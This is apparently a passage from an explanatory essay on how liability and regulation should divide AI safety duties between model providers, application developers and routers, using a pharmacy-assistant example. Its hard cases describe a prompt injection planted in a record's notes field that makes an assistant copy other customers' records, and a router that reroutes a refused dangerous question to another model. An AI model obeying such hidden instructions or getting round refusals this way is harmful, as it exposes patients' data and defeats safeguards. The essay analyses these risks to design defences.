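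However, the companies may not buy the checks. A company with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so a $10 million loss costs it only $1 million. If Provider A does nothing, the check lowers the company's expected liability from $20,000 to $10,000 a year. The check costs $30,000, so the company skips it. If Provider A adds its safeguard, the check saves the company only $5,000.

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company in this position also has too much reason to sell risky products. With the safeguard but no check, the product causes $100,000 of expected harm a year, of which the company expects to pay $10,000. It would launch the product to earn $25,000 a year, even if nobody else benefited, although the expected harm is four times those earnings.

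A negligence rule helps because a company that takes reasonable care avoids all liability. Without Provider A's safeguard, a company needs $3 million in assets before the check pays for itself under strict liability. Under negligence, it needs only $1.5 million if courts treat the check as part of reasonable care, so the company with $1 million still skips it.

Even companies that can pay damages in full may skip the check if the law splits every loss in half. With the safeguard in place, the check prevents $50,000 of expected losses per product. A company that bears half of those losses saves only $25,000, less than the check costs. Dividing damages by fault, as Colorado does for discrimination claims, works better because a company that skipped a worthwhile check pays a larger share.

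Provider A also needs a reason to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to AI supply chains and concludes that any party with nothing at stake will invest too little in prevention. In one of its examples, a human supervisor can be liable for approving a bad decision, while the designer of the memory or search component that caused it is not. Standard contracts similarly reduce what Provider A has at stake by making its customers cover claims over their products.

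### Four ways to get the check done

Shavell discusses several remedies for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. The example shows how they would work if Provider A had already added its safeguard.

The law could require every company to carry $10 million of insurance. A fair premium would be $100,000 a year without the check and $50,000 with it, so a company would have good reason to spend $30,000 on the check. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the company runs the check properly. If it can't, every company pays the same premium and has no reason to run the check. Insurance could then make things worse, because an insured company no longer risks losing even its own $1 million.

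Another option is to let only companies with substantial assets sell these products. Requiring at least $10 million in assets would give each company a full stake in the outcome, but it would shut out small companies that could easily afford a $50,000 insurance premium.

The law could instead make Provider A pay whatever its customers can't. If each of the 100 companies has $1 million, Provider A bears $9 million of each loss. The checks would save it $4.5 million a year, so Provider A would gain by paying their full $3 million cost, perhaps through a discount for customers who run them. Shavell notes that this remedy depends on the party made to pay having assets of its own and some control over the party that can't. Provider A has both when it runs the model itself, but a company that has published its model's weights may not know who its customers are.

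Finally, a regulator could order the companies to run the check. This works even if the companies have little money, but the regulator has to know which checks are worth their cost. The companies would also still escape most of the cost of any remaining accidents, so they would have too much reason to launch risky products.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

An order to one company can change what the other does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this with two players, a generalist that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use.

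The game has four steps:

1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the technology up to some level of safety, or drops out.
4. The specialist raises it further, sells the product or drops out. If either company drops out, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The generalist raises it to β₀ at a cost of β₀², and the specialist then raises it to β₁ at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². The product earns revenue equal to β₁, so safer products earn more, but each extra step costs a company more than its previous one.

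If the companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The total safety level is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's current 0.5. The generalist can then spend nothing on safety, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

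That drop is small, but a weaker rule can lower safety more. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by investing as before, so the rule changes nothing. Above 0.5, the rule requires more than the market already provided, so it can't lower safety.

In the paper's own calculation, the companies also renegotiate their shares once they know the rule. The generalist then gets about 88% of the revenue, and the specialist makes no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, whenever both companies get part of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire.

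Regulating both companies avoids the problem. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies couldn't achieve this through a non-binding agreement, because once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75, which would leave the generalist with a profit of only 0.125. The generalist would foresee this and invest less. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

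A law that set a low standard for medical assistants and no standard for the models they are built on could hurt the pharmacy firm. Provider A could then do less work on medical errors and leave the firm to do that work instead.

This finding depends on the assumptions that customers pay more for safer products and that the regulator can measure safety and punish every breach. The analysis also treats safety as one quantity that either company can supply. A pharmacy firm can add checks for missed drug interactions, but it can't make up for an AI model that helps people build nerve agents. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist still backfired when Laufer and colleagues simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the companies chose performance as well as safety.

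Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no such effect in a model where several specialists compete. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the simple cost formula that Laufer and colleagues used and partly to their leaving out competition. The specialists also respond differently to a less safe model. In the unregulated game above, the specialist adds 0.25 however safe the model is, whereas Tsoy's specialists aim for a particular level of safety and make up any shortfall themselves, so a minimum below that level has no effect.

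Tsoy still finds that the provider may invest too little. A safer AI model benefits all of the provider's customers, but the provider negotiates its fee with each one separately and captures only part of the gain. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the provider never lowers overall safety, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

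If Laufer and colleagues are right, a weak rule for the specialist alone can lower safety, so the generalist needs a standard too. In Tsoy's model, a rule for the specialists alone doesn't lower safety. Neither paper tests its model against the behaviour of real companies, so they can't show how often weak rules lower safety in practice.

### Five proposals and their backers

Several groups have proposed ways to divide these duties. They disagree mainly about whether each one should depend on a company's role, the component it runs, what it knows, or how much it has changed the model.

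BSA, a trade association that lobbies for business-software companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce, wants each company's duties to depend on its role. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* distinguishes developers, integrators (who build a model into an application) and deployers. A developer knows how it made the model but not how others use it, and an integrator knows what it changed. A deployer knows how the system is used, so BSA says it should arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints. BSA compares this to privacy law, which gives different duties to the company that decides why to process data and the company that processes it on instruction.

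The principle is sensible and also convenient for BSA's members, because it protects each of them from responsibility for what the others do. BSA describes at length how knowledge is divided between the three roles but doesn't propose requiring anyone to share it.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) assigns duties by component instead. Its founding members in 2024 included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI product into five layers: the business use, the information, the application, the platform and the model. Under the framework, each component should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result even if others do some of the work.

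CoSAI's framework gives the application developer many of the duties, including responsibility for the product's safety systems, but it makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning, even when the customer does the work. If the pharmacy firm's suppliers followed the framework, Provider A would have to answer for the tuned model, which is more than the standard contracts or EU law require of it. The framework is voluntary, though, and leaves penalties to laws and contracts.

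The framework is also the most useful on halting. Its example for autonomous agents has five levels of intervention, from gentle guidance to an emergency shutdown. A safety violation calls for a halt within ten seconds, on the authority of an incident commander. Under the framework, companies that run agents with the most independence should test their off switches every month or after each deployment.

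Barrett and colleagues, in a profile from a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, assign duties to organisations that have the information and ability to carry them out. An organisation should also take on a task if it has the opportunity to develop the ability. Otherwise, a company could avoid a duty by staying ignorant. Unlike CoSAI's framework, this principle can give the same task to two companies. This is useful when both can reduce a risk, but each may assume that the other is dealing with it. The profile is voluntary guidance written mainly for companies that train large models.

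The remaining two proposals concern companies that modify models. Williams and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, compare three options:

- Regulating the companies that modify models lets a regulator act directly against a dangerous change. But there are thousands of them, many are small, and they may not have enough access to the model to find or fix a problem.
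- Regulating the original developer covers far fewer companies, which already do some of the work. It may also encourage them to spy on customers or forbid useful changes, and it does little for published weights.
- Relying on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law avoids new regulation, but companies may ignore the guidance, and injured people may struggle to prove who was careless.

They recommend starting with voluntary guidance. Any law on frontier models should also require the original developer to consider how customers might modify its model and, where feasible, to guard against dangerous modifications. Governments should monitor whether modified models cause harm before regulating the companies that modify them.

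If that became necessary, they would apply only to a company that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. The company would have to register and show that it had kept the risk acceptable. This would cover someone who removes the refusals from a published frontier model, which the EU's one-third threshold usually doesn't. It probably wouldn't cover the pharmacy firm, which might weaken its model's refusals without knowing it.

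*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, who teaches operations management, proposes a test for whether a modification is substantial. The test combines a computing threshold for the size of the change with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. A company that makes a substantial change would become both the provider of a new model under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the EU's product liability rules.

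The proposal also includes joint testing, in which the original developer would test its model on standard benchmarks and the company that adapted it would test the result in its intended use. If the developer keeps a copy of the original, the two companies can also compare the adapted model with it, a task that the contracts and laws assign to nobody. A database of models and modifications would record who had changed what.

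Neither pair of academic proposals protects an obvious commercial interest, and their gaps come more from their subject matter. For example, both papers on modification cover routers only briefly, because a router usually modifies nothing.

### How they handle four hard cases

CoSAI's framework gives the most specific answers to the cases below. Barrett and colleagues propose a vaguer rule, but it adapts better to companies that nobody anticipated. No proposal adequately addresses a developer that can't pay.

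| | Danger from model and tools together | Router switches models | Developer can't pay | Unannounced update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | Integrator, which may know little about the model | No role for a router | Not covered | Developer knows, but has no stated duty to tell |
| CoSAI | Application developer, with separate duties for the others | Platform keeps controls consistent across models | Left to laws and contracts | Model provider documents versions and changes |
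| Barrett and colleagues | Each party does what it has the knowledge and ability to do | Router, for what only it can see | Duties may pass to others, but not the bill | Provider, because only it knows |
| Williams and colleagues | Original developer considers likely tools; others only if the risk is unacceptable | Mostly outside their scope | Original developer's duties remain | Clear version labels, as voluntary guidance |
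| Hacker and Holweg | Original developer tests the model; customer tests it in use | Customer needs a separate test for each model | Small firm stays liable, even if it has no money | Saved original shows what has changed |

#### A danger that appears only in combination

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the notes field of a dispensing record, telling the assistant to open other customers' records and copy them into its answer. Provider A has tested its model against instructions hidden in web pages, the firm has tested its record reader with ordinary records, and both parts passed. The combination is still dangerous because the model sometimes follows hidden instructions and can now use the reader to open every record in the shop.

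BSA's proposal classes the firm as the integrator. BSA says integrators usually cannot directly see how the model was developed, so the firm may not know how often the model obeys hidden instructions.

CoSAI works through almost the same case, in which a hidden attack makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such attacks and must document it. The platform must keep each customer's systems separate. The application developer must restrict what data the chatbot can reach, and the organisation using it must have an incident plan and decide which data are sensitive. Each company is then responsible for a specific failure, which makes it harder for them to blame one another.

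This also fits the economic reasoning. The cheapest precaution is probably to limit the record reader to the record of the customer at the counter, and only the firm can do that. Provider A should still make its model more resistant, because that would help thousands of products.

CoSAI's approach becomes less clear as agents become more independent. For the most autonomous agents, it makes the application developer and the agent software's supplier share accountability, which contradicts its rule of one accountable party. If the firm let the assistant approve prescriptions overnight, the two companies could have the kind of dispute the framework is meant to prevent.

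Hacker and Holweg's comparison of the original and adapted models shows where a fault appeared, but not necessarily who could most easily have prevented it. They think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the adaptation if the original model behaves well and the adapted one doesn't. When harmless training data weakens a model's refusals, the fault appears only in the customer's copy. Yet Provider A knows about the effect and could mix safety examples into every customer's training, while each customer would have to discover the problem separately. Hacker and Holweg make an exception for a developer that fails to warn of known limitations, which might cover this case.

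#### A router that switches models

Here, when Provider A blocks a dangerous question, the router automatically sends it to Provider B, whose model answers it. Only the router sees both requests as they happen.

BSA's proposal has no role that fits the router. Williams and colleagues exclude companies that use a model unchanged, and they leave model hubs and hosting companies for further research. Joint testing helps the firm prepare, since it can test its product separately with Provider B's model. But a router that chose among ten models would require ten sets of tests, so the firm would have to keep its list of models short.

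CoSAI considers applications that use several models. It makes the platform responsible for applying consistent security controls across the models, and the model providers accountable for keeping their safety features consistent. The providers' duty is unrealistic, because Provider A and Provider B compete and neither can decide what the other's model refuses. The platform's duty is more useful. A router could meet it by treating one provider's safety refusal as a reason not to try the next provider, although CoSAI doesn't spell this out.

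The principle from Barrett and colleagues leads to the same conclusion more directly. The router has the information and can easily act on it, so it should. The principle would also apply to a new kind of intermediary, whereas BSA would need to add a role and CoSAI might need to redefine a layer.

#### An application developer with no money

Suppose the pharmacy firm files for bankruptcy, as Character.AI did in October 2026, and has to lay off its staff. The pharmacies keep using the assistant for three weeks, until Provider A notices the unpaid bill, but nobody reads their reports or runs the daily test questions. When a patient bleeds after a missed drug interaction, the firm has no money left to pay compensation.

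A framework that makes one party accountable for each component is fragile here, because that party may no longer exist. CoSAI advises companies to settle consequences and remedies in their contracts, but a contract is worth little if the other company has no assets. The indemnity that protects Provider A has the same weakness. If the firm that gave it has $1 million and the court awards $10 million, Provider A or the patient bears most of the loss.

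Hacker and Holweg would give small companies simpler compliance options while keeping them liable for harm. Less paperwork is reasonable for a ten-person firm. But liability does little to motivate a company with few assets, as the $30,000 check showed. Any simplification should therefore keep the important tests.

Regulating the original developer, as Williams and colleagues recommend, would at least keep Provider A's safeguard working after the firm collapsed, but it would not replace the firm's own check. Under Barrett and colleagues' rule, some of the firm's duties would pass to others. With the firm's staff gone, Provider A might be the only company able to switch the assistant off, and it should then do so once it knew of the problem. Switching it off would protect future patients, but no proposal specifies who should compensate the patient who has already bled. Shavell's remedies,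 such as compulsory insurance, address compensation directly, and any of the five proposals could include them.

#### An update that nobody announces

Provider A adjusts a safety classifier on a Tuesday night without changing the model's version name. The assistant now refuses some ordinary questions about opioid doses. The firm finds out the next day, when pharmacists start to complain.

This is the easiest of the four cases to assign, because only one party knows about the change. A notice might take an employee at Provider A half a day to write. Without it, each customer has to detect the change by testing, and many will miss it. Customers still have work to do after a notice, because only the firm can find out how the change affects answers to questions about opioids.

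All the proposals are compatible with a duty to give notice, but only some include one. BSA observes that developers know how they made their models but proposes no such duty. CoSAI expects model providers to publish version information and document changes. That would help the firm if Provider A treated an adjusted classifier as a change to the model, which the framework doesn't clearly require. Williams and colleagues want clear version labels, but only as voluntary guidance, and a label doesn't help when the version stays the same. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a saved original, which would let Provider A confirm afterwards that the model itself hadn't changed. This would suggest that the classifier had.

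Provider A may sometimes have a good reason to withhold details of a change at first. If it is closing a gap that criminals are using, a detailed warning could prompt them to exploit it sooner or help them get around the fix. Provider A could still tell customers, when it makes the change, that the model may refuse more questions about medicines, and explain the rest later. The firm could then run its medicine tests that night instead of waiting for a pharmacist to complain.
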